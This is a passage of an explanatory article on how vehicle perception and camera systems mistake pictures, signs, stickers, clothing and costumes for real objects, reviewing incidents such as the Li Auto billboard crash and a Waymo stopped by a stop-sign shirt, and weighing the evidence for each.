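# How machine perception confuses depictions of objects with real objects

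## What does it mean for a machine to mistake a picture for the thing?

Machine perception is the software that turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, including any people, parked vans and open road. The description sometimes includes something that is present only as a picture. In September 2020, a Tesla in Sydney stopped because its software had classed a radio presenter's photograph on a bus as a pedestrian, according to Automotive World's *The limits of computer vision are coming into sharp focus*, which draws on a video by the car's owner. The software was right in one sense, because the bus did show a man, but no man was standing there.

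A depiction is anything that shows an object without being that object, such as a photograph, poster, screen image, projection, painting or printed sign. The referent is the real object it shows. In Sydney, the depiction was the advert and the referent was the presenter, who was somewhere else. Robot arms, face scanners and software agents also encounter depictions, but a car is the easiest example to follow because anyone can observe the result of its mistake.

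### From the camera image to the brakes

A camera delivers a grid of coloured pixels many times a second. Usually, the first step in interpreting it is to run an object detector, a trained model that finds objects in an image. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a guide to automated content analysis, contrasts detectors with simpler classifiers, which only name what an image contains. A detector also marks where each object is by drawing a "bounding box" around it. Many detectors first propose regions that might hold an object, then classify each region. Several regions usually overlap on the same object, so the detector keeps the one that frames it best.

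Each surviving box has a class and a confidence score, such as "person, 0.94". The developers choose a threshold, and the software discards any box that scores below it. Lowering the threshold misses fewer real people but produces more false alarms. The score measures how strongly the pixels resemble what the model learned to label as a person, and includes no separate estimate of whether a real person is there. Mannion (2019), in *Vulnerable road user detection*, counts small and half-hidden pedestrians among the hardest objects to detect, so a life-size, well-lit advertising photograph may well outscore a real child between two parked cars.

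Tracking software then links the boxes from one frame to the next, which gives each object a speed and a direction. It also filters out brief errors, since a reflection in one frame may be gone in the next, as Mannion points out. A figure in a bus advert passes that check because it appears in every frame and moves smoothly with the bus. A check on scene geometry is more likely to catch the error, since pedestrians should be standing on the ground and a figure on a bus usually appears above it.

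A single camera is poor at judging depth, so many automated vehicles carry other sensors as well. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and builds up a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves, giving a coarser outline but measuring speed directly. Combining data from these sensors and the cameras into one estimate of the surroundings is called sensor fusion. The Tesla in Sydney had no lidar, which would have detected the flat, solid surface of the bus where the camera software had placed a man. Such a reading would support the detection of a pedestrian if engineers had built the fusion software to check for a solid object, but would count against it if they had built the software to check for the shape of a person.

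In the last step, the software predicts where each object will go, plans a path and sends commands to the steering and brakes. The prediction can affect whether the car brakes. According to the tweet that the Australian technology site EFTM relied on, the Sydney car treated the presenter as someone about to step out from behind the bus. If the same photograph had been on a wall well back from the road, the car might have shown a box on the screen without braking.

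How much the decision matters also depends on what the car is allowed to do. A driver assistance system warns, brakes or steers while a human driver stays responsible. One such system is automatic emergency braking, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required for new light vehicles in a 2024 rule. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* describes sensors and sub-systems that detect an imminent crash and apply the brakes if the driver has not, or brake harder if the driver has braked too weakly. A driverless car has no driver to override the software by pressing the accelerator.

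This chain of separate steps is the traditional design. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace a shift towards "end-to-end" systems, which learn all the steps from sensor data to driving plan together. Many of these still keep internal maps or object lists that an engineer can inspect. Others don't, such as the "action-only" models described in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which turn sensor data directly into driving commands. If a car running such a model brakes for a poster, there may be no box labelled "person" in the system, leaving the braking as the only evidence of the confusion.

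It helps to define a false positive broadly, as a detection, or a reaction such as braking, where no real object of that kind is present. Researchers who score detectors use finer categories. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates boxes that are the wrong size for a real pedestrian, boxes that sit slightly off a real pedestrian, and boxes unrelated to any pedestrian. It argues that false alarms among a real crowd disturb driving less than unrelated ones, which seems right, since the car ought to be slowing for the crowd anyway. A printed figure on an empty street and a lamp post mistaken for a person both count as unrelated boxes, though they have little else in common, because these categories record where the box lands and not what was actually there.

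### Bodies, signs, spaces and costumes

**A pictured body** is a flat depiction of a solid person, animal or vehicle, as in the Sydney case. Mannion names large advertisements featuring people as a source of false detections. *bAdvertisement*, a study of printed adverts and driver assistance, includes an example of a standard detector marking the people in a bus advert as pedestrians, so the problem isn't limited to one carmaker. The physical difference is large and in principle measurable by a machine, because a real person, unlike a printed one, has depth, moves their limbs and shifts against the background as the car approaches.

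**A pictured road sign** is a stranger case, because a road sign is already a picture. A stop sign is a flat red octagon of metal with a word on it, so a full-size printed photograph of one is nearly the same object. A real sign binds drivers because a road authority put it at that spot, for that road, and the copy lacks that authority. In 2021, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021), a Tesla owner found that his car always came to a full stop at the same place in the middle of a road. His video showed it responding to a stop sign pictured on a billboard. Measuring that sign's depth more accurately would have helped very little, because a real stop sign is flat too.

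A sign's location is a better clue to whether it is real than its appearance, but at least one commercial product took no account of location. *bAdvertisement* (2022) reports that the camera of the Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver assistance device, accepted images of traffic signs that appeared among the leaves of a tree, and concludes that the device classified signs by shape and ignored their surroundings. The result shows that a system can read signs competently without accounting for where signs belong, but it covers one device on a closed road and can't be generalized to current cars.

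Signs raise a problem that pictures of people don't, because a real sign may not be in force. Business Insider mentions a Tesla confused by a truck carrying traffic lights, which were real but not controlling traffic. The same problem occurs in software that warns pedestrians about construction sites. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) describes the system detecting real construction objects that were not in use. The detections were "technically accurate", but the study counts them as false positives because the objects didn't affect whether anyone could walk there. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a sign applies to this road now than whether it is real, which is only a rough proxy.

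**A pictured or mirrored space** can make software miss a real obstacle. A mural of a road running into the distance, or a mirrored wall, shows room that does not exist, so the software may report that the way is clear. A car that treats painted space as real could drive into a wall, whereas one that brakes for a poster only loses some time and perhaps startles the driver behind. Mirrors can also add objects to a scene. The object in a reflection exists at that moment and is often close by, which need not be true of a printed one. A cyclist reflected in a shop window is not behind the glass but is probably nearby, and software that discarded the reflection would lose a useful warning.

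**A costume** gives a real body a misleading surface. In *The big worry with self-driving taxis is that Brits can't be trusted*, Walker recalls a television sketch in which a man dressed as a snail crawls slowly across a London zebra crossing on his belly. The example is a joke in an opinion column, and no car was fooled. Any depth sensor would detect him, but the object detector may not classify him as a person. If it has no category for giant snails, it may report nothing, an unknown object, or an animal, and the planner may then predict the person's movement incorrectly.

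Because these cases differ, no single remedy will work for all of them. A check that rejects anything flat would remove the printed pedestrian, but it would also remove every genuine stop sign. If signs were exempt, the billboard would get through again. The mural is correctly measured as flat, but the right response is to stop for the wall, and software that had learned to disregard flat things would not stop. The man in the snail costume isn't flat, so he would pass the check and stay misclassified. A rule about location would help with signs, which belong in a limited number of places, but much less with people, who can turn up anywhere. The safe default also differs, because ignoring a printed person is harmless, while ignoring a costumed one could kill him.

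### Lookalikes and adversarial patterns

Many perception errors don't involve mistaking a depiction for the real thing. In the best-known example, a Tesla owner posted a clip in 2021 in which his car, on a highway, repeatedly registered a low, yellowish moon as a yellow traffic light. Business Insider reports a second owner with a similar video. To a model working from a small patch of pixels, the moon resembles a traffic light in colour and apparent size, but it doesn't depict one. This is a lookalike error, and a model with better recognition would label the moon correctly. Tesla seems to have made this kind of improvement for another lookalike, a roadside Burger King sign that one owner's car took for a stop sign until a software update fixed the error.

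A flawless recogniser shown the advert on the bus would still report a man, and might do so with more confidence than a mediocre one. I expect better recognition alone to reduce errors like the one with the moon, where the system misidentifies what it sees. Errors like the one with the poster, where it correctly identifies what a picture shows but treats it as real, would probably remain about as common.

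An adversarial pattern is an image or texture computed to make a trained model give a wrong answer. Humans see only noise, a few stickers or nothing odd at all, and never what the model detects, so the pattern is not a depiction by this test. The picture on the Sydney bus is one, because a passer-by also sees the man that the software detects. Phantoms, the projected or displayed images that researchers use in attacks, are depictions too, because people recognise at once what they show.

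### Recognition and presence

All of this involves two separate judgements. The first is about content, meaning what this part of the image shows. The second is about presence, meaning whether that thing is here, at this distance, now. Human drivers make both so quickly that they rarely notice the difference. Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) says that for a self-driving car "every human-shaped blob" in the video counts as a pedestrian. This criticism is mainly about lost social detail, such as whether someone is running for a bus, but it applies equally to presence.

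For some jobs, a detector only has to identify what an image shows. The detectors in *Do You See What I See?* search uploaded photographs for weapons, drugs and similar content, so a picture of a gun is what the operator wants to find. If the same kind of detector were used in a car, correctly identifying an object in a picture would be a false positive, because the car has to detect objects that are physically there.

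A machine can also be right that something is present when the object is only a likeness. The American braking rule (Federal Register, 2024) specifies pedestrian test dummies by their size, posture, appearance and radar properties, and a car has to brake for them. A solid object in the car's path is reason enough to brake, whether or not it is a real person.

A little probability shows why the content of an image cannot settle presence by itself. Call the pixels inside the box $x$, and suppose that they come either from a real person or from a picture of one. Then

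$$P(\text{real}\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid \text{real})\,P(\text{real})}{P(x\mid \text{real})\,P(\text{real})+P(x\mid \text{picture})\,P(\text{picture})}$$

If the picture is good enough that both sources are equally likely to produce $x$, those likelihoods cancel, and the answer depends only on how common real people are compared with pictured ones. If a street had 99 real people for every poster, the best answer from the pixels alone would be 99% "real". That answer would be well calibrated over the whole street but wrong at every poster. Only further evidence could change it, such as the edge of the advert around the figure, or the figure's movement or measured depth.

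## What has gone wrong with billboards, bus adverts and illuminated signs?

In spring 2024, a Li Auto L9, a large Chinese SUV, was on the G70 Expressway in Hubei province with its driver assistance system switched on. A billboard high above the road ahead showed pictures of Wuling vans. The car braked hard, and the driver behind could not stop in time and hit it. *误把广告牌当真车 高速紧急刹车致后车追尾* (2024), in the Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报 (Haixia Dushi Bao), reports that the crash set off two airbags, slightly injured the owner's hand and face, and damaged the back of his car. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* gives his speed as just under 50 mph.

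Li Auto investigated and accepted that its software was at fault for mistaking the pictured vehicle for a real one parked ahead, as Wu (2024) reported in *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China's Li Auto Says*. This is strong evidence, because the company was best placed to find out what the car had detected and had commercial reasons to blame something else.

The traffic police nevertheless held the L9's owner fully responsible. Police normally blame the driver who runs into the car in front, so they seem to have treated the needless stop as the owner's act. Li Auto's customer service told 海峡都市报 that drivers must watch the road, hold the wheel and take over in an emergency. Taking over is hard in a case like this, because a driver who is watching the road sees no emergency until the car brakes.

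Some English-language reports wrongly said or implied that the car had lidar. CarExpert reported that its lidar had detected the vans. The Autopian listed lidar among the sensors that had failed to prevent the error, although its picture caption notes that cheaper versions of the L9 don't have it. Li Auto's customer service identified the car as an L9 Pro, which detects obstacles with cameras and millimetre-wave radar. We therefore can't learn from this crash whether lidar would have exposed the billboard. An expert who spoke to Wu described this type of radar as precise but less sensitive to objects that aren't moving. If that is right, the software had little information except from the camera when it judged a van that seemed to be parked.

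A developer of self-driving technology told 海峡都市报 that such errors are quite common in driver assistance systems. Checking whether an object touches the ground can rule out some of them. The developer said that a two-camera system built to stop vehicles hitting low structures already measures an object's height above the road.

A year earlier, in May 2023, another Li Auto car, an L7, made an emergency stop on an ordinary national road for a billboard showing the sprinter Su Bingtian. Both Wu and 海峡都市报 call this an accident, but neither describes a collision or an injury. Wu adds that cars from Xpeng, Nio, Aito and Tesla have had similar accidents, but gives no date or place for any of them.

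### A stop sign in the wrong place

In 2021, Andy Weedman's Tesla kept stopping for a stop sign on a billboard. On 14 April he posted that his Model 3 "kept slamming on the brakes" where there was no stop sign, and that he had noticed the billboard only after a few drives. He then filmed the car with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, switched on. According to Futurism, the video shows it braking from 35 mph to a standstill. There were no reports of a crash or injury.

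Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* explains that the billboard was a reminder to stop for school buses. The advert showed a police officer next to the stop sign who would have been about 20 feet tall in real life, so any human driver would know that the sign was part of a picture.

Most owner videos show a single event, so a viewer can't rule out that something else made the car brake. Weedman's car stopped repeatedly at the same place, which makes coincidence unlikely. The evidence would be stronger if the stops had ended when the advert changed or someone covered it, but neither outlet reports such a check.

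Weedman expected more training to fix the problem. Jalopnik agreed that Tesla could probably train its cars to ignore stop signs on billboards, but warned that they might then ignore a real stop sign standing in front of a billboard. The objection is serious because running a real stop sign is usually much more dangerous than stopping for a false one. A developer who can't reliably tell the two apart has good reason to accept some needless stops, at least on slow roads. The L9 crash shows that a needless stop on an expressway can also hurt people.

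### Adverts on buses

The presenter pictured on the Sydney bus was Ben Fordham, then the new breakfast host on the radio station 2GB. David Jones, an electronics engineer who runs the EEVBlog channel on YouTube, posted the video of his Tesla reacting to the advert on 27 September 2020. The car stopped more than once, according to EFTM, and no one reported any harm.

B&T's *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham’s Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian* widened the story to "Tesla cars" in disarray across the city, though it mentions no evidence beyond Jones's video. Neither outlet quotes Tesla. On air, Fordham apologised for his face and said he was a real person but "not all over Sydney".

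EFTM blamed the car's "facial recognition feature". That is almost certainly wrong, because a car that brakes for pedestrians only needs to detect people, not identify them.

Press reports from November 2018 describe a traffic camera system in the Chinese city of Ningbo that mistook a face on a bus advert for a pedestrian. The system identified people crossing against a red light and displayed their faces on a public screen. It displayed Dong Mingzhu, the head of the appliance maker Gree, whose face was on the side of a passing bus. The city's traffic police acknowledged the mistake, deleted the record and promised to upgrade the system. The software had identified her correctly, so more accurate face matching would not have prevented the error. She was falsely accused in public, and a less famous person might have found the accusation harder to clear up.

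The case reported most widely in recent coverage is probably an old one. In early 2026, John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at the University of York, told a Science Media Centre briefing on driverless taxis about a driverless car that had made an emergency stop because of a life-size advert on a bus for the film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* The car's software had taken the pictured actors for people standing in the road. The Telegraph published the story, and DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* repeated it, adding that no one reported any injuries.

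The film came out in August 2015. Buses usually carry film adverts for a few weeks around the release, so the stop most likely happened that year, more than ten years before the press reported it. McDermid does not seem to have given a date, and the retellings don't include how he learned of the incident.

McDermid didn't name a manufacturer either. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* names Waymo in its headline but states in the text that he never mentioned the company. Google was testing driverless cars in 2015, but so were other developers, and Google's project only took the name Waymo in December 2016. The article also suggests that Waymo's cars had become too cautious after complaints in 2025 about how they behaved near school buses. If the incident happened in 2015, those complaints can't have caused it, and it is very weak evidence about the cars that companies are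 now preparing for London.

### Illuminated signs and misread signals

Signs and lights can also cause errors when they don't depict anything. The Burger King sign that a Tesla mistook for a stop sign in 2020 is a lookalike, as the previous section explained. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that the car slowed to a stop and that no one was harmed. Burger King then used the episode in an advertising campaign, which helps explain why it is so widely known.

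In *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻 (Shangguan News) interviewed Kang Lin, who tests driver assistance systems professionally. He was travelling at 90 km/h on an elevated road between Shanghai and Changzhou when he saw a sign that should have read "slow". Most of the character had fallen off, leaving only a ring of flashing red lights. Kang guessed that the system would mistake the ring for a red traffic light, and he already had his foot on the accelerator when the car braked. He overrode it at once and nobody hit him from behind. An ordinary driver would probably have reacted later. This is one person's account with no published data, but it shows how an illuminated sign can resemble a traffic signal without depicting one.

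It is unclear whether the most serious recent incident belongs with these cases. At about 6 pm on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot operated by Starship Technologies for Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A city bus driver braked sharply but still hit it, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), which drew on reporting by the Estonian broadcaster ERR.

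Starship attributed the misread signal in Tallinn in late October to the lighting at night, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. In *闯红灯撞公交还肇事逃逸*, the Chinese technology writer 科技小蘑菇 (2026) writes that the company's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed bright billboards and traffic lights for disorienting the robot. Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

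This explanation leaves the advertisement's role unclear. Its glare may have made the red signal hard to see, or the software may have taken a green patch of the advert for a green light, which would be a lookalike error. The robot would have mistaken a depiction for the real thing only if the advert showed a traffic signal or a green walking figure, and none of the reports describes what was on it. The advert may also have played no part. If the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from where the robot stood, the software may have read a real green light meant for cars. 科技小蘑菇 fairly objects that billboards and traffic lights are normal at a city junction, so a robot that can't cope with them isn't ready to cross there.

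What happened next is also disputed. Loštšin (2026) reported for ERR, in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, that the robot had left before the police arrived. Starship replied that its data showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes. Both accounts could be true if the police took longer than that to arrive.

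### How strong is the evidence?

An owner's video is good evidence that a car braked or showed a false object on its screen, but weaker evidence of the cause, because viewers can't see what the software detected unless the screen shows it. Repeated stops at the same place help identify the cause, as in Weedman's case.

Manufacturers and operators can usually examine the machine's records, so their statements can be the best evidence of a cause, but they also have an interest in avoiding blame. Li Auto blamed its own software for the L9 crash, which makes its statement easier to believe. Starship partly blamed the surroundings and has not published data that would let outsiders check its explanation.

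Official findings often don't address whether the software made a mistake. The police in Hubei decided who was responsible for the crash, but nothing in the reports suggests that they examined the software. In Tallinn, a board member of the transport company said that the police would have to establish what had happened, and The Machine Record lists only press reports for the case. The Ningbo police did confirm an error, but they ran the system themselves, so their statement is closer to a company's admission than to an independent finding. No independent body has published a technical investigation of any of these incidents.

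| Incident | Main evidence | Support for the claimed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Li Auto L9 and pictured vans, 2024 | Company admission and video | Strong |
| Ningbo camera and Dong Mingzhu, 2018 | Police acknowledgement | Strong |
| Tesla and stop sign on billboard, 2021 | Owner's video of a repeated stop | Fairly strong |
| Tesla and Sydney bus advert, 2020 | Owner's video | Fairly strong |
| Li Auto L7 and pictured sprinter, 2023 | Press reports with few details | Moderate |
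| Broken "slow" sign, reported in 2025 | Professional tester's account | Moderate, but not a depiction |
| Starship robot in Tallinn, 2026 | Operator's explanation | Weak for the advert's role |
| *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* advert, probably 2015 | Expert's anecdote with no date or maker | Weak |

Details also change as stories spread. After the Tallinn crash, the transport company reported "up to nine" injured. This became nine in Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, and "at least nine" in the article by 科技小蘑菇, which also moved the crash from the evening to the morning rush hour. CarExpert reported no injuries in the L9 crash, although the owner had described his own. Ten articles about an incident may therefore contain no more evidence than the one report they all copied.

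### Why these cases give no rate

Nobody can work out from these incidents how often cars brake for pictures. The number of published cases, $N$, depends on three quantities:

$$N = E \times p \times q$$

Here $E$ is the number of times that a car with such a system passes a suitable picture, $p$ is the chance that it brakes, and $q$ is the chance that someone identifies the picture as the cause and publishes the case. Only $N$ is known. Suppose, for illustration, that cars pass such pictures a billion times and ten cases become public. That would fit a system that brakes once in a million passes, with one event in a hundred becoming public. It would fit equally well with a system a hundred times worse, which brakes once in ten thousand passes, with one event in ten thousand becoming public.

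The published cases are also not a fair sample. Fordham, Su Bingtian, Dong Mingzhu and the stars of a spy film are all famous, and Burger King is a global brand. There is no reason to expect a person detector to react more strongly to famous people, but journalists are much less likely to report on a car that brakes for an unknown model in a shampoo advert. The cases also span about eleven years, if the *U.N.C.L.E.* stop did happen in 2015. Manufacturers change their software many times in such a period, so even a good estimate for 2020 would be of little use for judging a car sold today.

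The benefits of automatic braking are easier to measure than the harm from needless stops, because crashes leave records. CarExpert cites a 2022 US study that found about half as many crashes among cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. There is no comparable figure for the harm from needless stops, which usually leave no public record unless they end in a crash.

Drivers often report that a car braked on an empty road, and the cause is usually unknown. Even if there is a poster of a person nearby, it may not be the cause, because false detections also happen where there is no picture. Pandaily's *Li Auto Responds to the Vehicle Detects Pedestrians in Unmanned Cemetery* describes an L9 that displayed several pedestrians on an empty cemetery road. Li Auto attributed this to the limits of current sensors, though the car belonged to a series that combines lidar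 with cameras. Pandaily's *Visual Perception Bug Found in Li Auto’s L8 Pro* describes a car whose screen showed someone running after it at more than 60 km/h. The company blamed its vision software and mentioned water droplets on the rear camera.

Complaints to regulators rarely establish why a car braked. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), which opened an investigation into such complaints, lists 106 reports, but a driver who reports sudden braking can usually describe only what the car did. Finding the cause requires the car's stored data, a screen that showed the false object, or a return to the same place to see whether the car brakes again. Weedman noticed the billboard only after several drives, and someone who passed it once would probably have reported that the car stopped for no reason.

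## What happens when people or vehicles wear or carry the image?

Once drivers have noticed that cars stop for a billboard, the carmaker can mark its location on a map and program the software to ignore the sign there. That doesn't work for an image on a lorry or a shirt, which can turn up on any road.

Depth and movement, which can expose a printed pedestrian, are also less useful as checks when a person wears the image. An image on clothing moves with its wearer, at the height of a person, and has a solid body behind it. If the fusion software checks a camera detection by looking for a solid object in the same place, it will find the wearer, which doesn't confirm that the depicted object is real.

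Most real road signs are fixed to the ground, but drivers must also obey some that vehicles or people carry, so software can't dismiss a sign just because it moves. American school buses have a stop sign that swings out while children get on or off, and roadworkers hold stop signs on poles. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society lists failures to stop for school buses among recent incidents involving Waymo's driverless taxis. Software that discarded every moving sign would make such failures more common, and they are more dangerous than stopping for a sign that doesn't apply.

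A self-driving car has to classify the image and its carrier separately. It shouldn't stop for a stop sign printed on a shirt, but it must still avoid the person wearing the shirt.

### Traffic lights as cargo

Around the start of June 2021, a Tesla owner posted a video of his Model 3's screen, filmed while the car was travelling at about 80 mph on Autopilot. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun* describes a constant stream of traffic lights on the screen, flying out of the back of the lorry ahead and over the car. A second video, in Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, shows that the lorry was carrying real traffic lights.

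The stream of traffic lights probably appeared because the software assumed that traffic lights are fixed to the ground. At 80 mph, or about 36 metres per second, a car passes a fixed light 50 metres ahead in 1.4 seconds. These lights stayed ahead of the car, so the camera kept detecting them and the software seems to have kept placing new ones on the road. The software could have detected the error, because a light that stays the same distance ahead of a car travelling at 80 mph must be moving at that speed too.

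The car never seemed to brake for the lights, according to Futurism. This is slightly surprising, since Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page from the Model X manual, states that the function slows the car for all detected traffic lights, even ones that are off. The owner may not have switched on the function, which was optional in 2021. The function also uses GPS, so the software may have ruled out a junction there. The video is good evidence that the display was wrong, but not that the car reacted dangerously.

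Ignoring unlit traffic lights would be a poor remedy, because a dark signal still marks a junction during a power cut. Waymo designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they passed more than 7,000 dark signals during an outage one Saturday, according to a company statement that Stanford CIS quotes. For a car behind the lorry, the right response was to ignore the lights it carried and keep a normal distance from it.

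### Speed limits on the backs of lorries

In several European countries, lorries have round stickers showing their own speed limit, which a car's camera can mistake for the road's limit. A Honda CR-V manual hosted by ManualsLib lists lorries with a speed-limit sticker on the back among the causes of wrong readings. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* also includes signs attached to other vehicles. These warnings show that the manufacturers know about the problem, but they don't show how often it happens.

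The number on the sticker is correct for the lorry but doesn't apply to the car behind. The sticker can also stay in view for many kilometres, whereas a car passes a roadside sign in seconds.

The error matters more now that EU law requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which displays the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or tries to keep the car within it. Suppose a car is doing 110 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 130, and its camera reads the "80" on a lorry as the limit, which would put the car 37.5% over. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), a system with an audible warning would have to sound it after three seconds. A system that controls speed would start reducing power, although the driver could override it with the accelerator.

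Under the regulation's preamble, numerical signs that are actually present take precedence over any other information in the vehicle, including maps. This makes sense because roadworks often have temporary limits that no map shows. One approval test uses signs that are missing from the car's map data. A manufacturer therefore can't solve the sticker problem by always trusting the map over the camera.

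A sticker on a lorry has no such precedence in law, because the regulation defines an applicable road sign as one that applies to at least one lane of the carriageway. The software still has to recognise that the sticker isn't an applicable sign, and the technical requirements don't mention stickers on vehicles.

The organisation running the test can leave a car's misreading of a false sign out of the score if the sign was "stationary" and very lifelike. This might cover a billboard, but misreading a sticker on a moving lorry still counts against the car.

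The penalty is small, however. The main score is

$$TP_D=\frac{d_{\text{correct}}}{d_{\text{total}}}\times 100\%$$

where $d_{\text{total}}$ is the distance that counts towards the test and $d_{\text{correct}}$ is the part of it driven with the correct limit. A car needs at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each of three types of road. The standard test drive is 400 km long. If a car showed a lorry's limit for 2 km on ten separate occasions, it would lose only five percentage points. It might also meet no lorry with a sticker during the whole test.

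Thatcham Research, a British research centre funded by motor insurers, measured accuracy differently in tests of three cars published in June 2026, counting how often each car's system was right where the speed limit changed. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the worst car, which Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* identifies as an MG, was correct for 91.3% of the distance but only 74.3% of the changes. The best, a BMW i5, was correct for 98.39% of the distance and 90.3% of the changes. These figures cover misreadings of every kind, so they give no error rate for stickers.

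All three cars sometimes displayed speeds that are not legal limits in Britain, such as 15 or 100 mph. Checking each reading against the list of legal limits would catch those errors, but it wouldn't catch an "80" read from a sticker on the back of a lorry in France, where 80 km/h is an ordinary limit. The car should keep the road's limit and could use the sticker to predict the lorry's speed.

### Signs and words on clothing

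In 2024, Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, wore a shirt with a stop sign near Waymo's driverless taxis. A taxi stopped, then drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt, according to Mulach's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*. Some viewers objected that the car might have stopped because he seemed about to step into the road. Carr repeated the test from the footpath, and the taxis stopped in three of four attempts. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) records no actual harm.

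The repeat tests and the taxi driving on after Carr hid the shirt are partial answers to the objection. The evidence would be more convincing if he had also stood in the same places in a plain shirt, since a cautiously programmed car may stop for anyone close to the kerb. There were also only four attempts, so even if they were a fair sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The shirt probably affected some of the taxis, but the tests don't show how reliably.

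According to Carscoops, the taxis stopped only some of the time at night, perhaps because the shirt reflected less light than a real sign. Carr thought the software might have mistaken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. Carscoops found this reasonable, but Waymo had not responded to its request for comment.

If Carr is right, a rule to ignore signs attached to people would be dangerous at roadworks. Genuine hand-held signs may also cause trouble. Futurism describes a video of a Waymo taxi that jerked to a halt and did not turn left while a construction worker gestured and pointed a stop sign at it. It is unclear whether the sign, the gestures or both confused the software.

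Cones, work clothes and a sign held away from the body would help identify a real worker. When these are missing, the taxi can reasonably stop briefly on a quiet street, but it should not stay stopped for as long as someone displays a shirt, because any passer-by could then hold up the taxi and its passengers. It should move on carefully and keep tracking the wearer, who could still step into the road.

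A word on clothing has also misled a traffic enforcement camera. In June 2021, a woman walked through a bus lane in Bath, England, in a top with the word "knitter" on it. The system matched the word to the number plate KN19 TER, and the council sent a penalty to David and Paula Knight, who lived in Surrey and had not been near the city. The Independent's *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman’s top* gives the fine as £90. It had risen by about half to reach that amount, according to The Drive's *Driver Fined After Traffic Camera Thinks Pedestrian’s Shirt Is a License Plate*.

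This was a lookalike error, because the top showed a word rather than a picture of a number plate. Five of the seven characters match, and a capital I looks much like a 1. The change from T to 9 is harder to explain, but the woman's bag strap partly covered the word. British plates of this type have digits in the third and fourth positions, so software designed for that format may have been more likely to read those characters as digits.

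The Knights noticed that the photograph contained no vehicle. TransportXtra's *Bus lane camera’s sweater PCN was not a stitch-up* (2021) quotes one of them as having looked for the car in the picture. A vehicle detector or a quick check by staff could have caught the error before the council sent the penalty. The council cancelled it when the couple complained. As in the Ningbo case, the system attributed an offence to someone who wasn't there.

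### Costumes that hide a person

Costumes create the opposite danger, because the software may recognise the disguise and miss the person wearing it. Many children wear costumes on Halloween, and Waymo (2019) cites the US National Safety Council's finding that children are twice as likely to be hit by a car and killed that night as on any other.

In October 2015, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, invited employees' costumed children to spend time around its parked cars. Waymo's *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015) explains that this gave the sensors and software extra practice at recognising children in odd costumes. The cars were supposed to drive more cautiously around children because children can dart into the road and are easily hidden by parked vehicles. A bulky costume might make a child look like an adult, so a car could fail to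 take this extra care even if its software detected a person.

Four years later, Waymo described a group of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes dancing on a street corner in Arizona. Its system recognised that something strange was happening, and the car proceeded more cautiously. This approach is sensible because it doesn't depend on the software labelling the costumes correctly. But the company gave no detection rates and no comparison with people in ordinary clothes, and it had trained drivers in its cars that Halloween. The public evidence on costumes and cars is mostly anecdotal, and these posts are a company's account of its own product.

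The best-known failure involved a military robot. Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI, describes it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on an account by Phil Root of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. Marines walked around in front of the robot for six days to provide training data. On the seventh, they tried to touch it without being detected.

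All eight Marines evaded the AI security camera, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. *The AI battlefield* (2023), a review of the book in WashU's university magazine, adds that the sensor was in an exposed location, which makes it less likely that the terrain hid them.

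The somersaults are the most informative detail because those two marines wore no disguise. The system had learned what walking people look like, and it failed when people moved differently. Scharre calls this distributional shift, meaning that the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. More varied training would probably have helped. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is even weaker evidence about systems in 2026. The account also comes from one official's memory of a single day.

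A car has an advantage over that robot because it can avoid a moving cardboard box without detecting the marines underneath. As with the snail costume, though, a missing label can lead the car to mispredict the box's path, because a box with a person inside can change direction on its own.

### Figures that look like people

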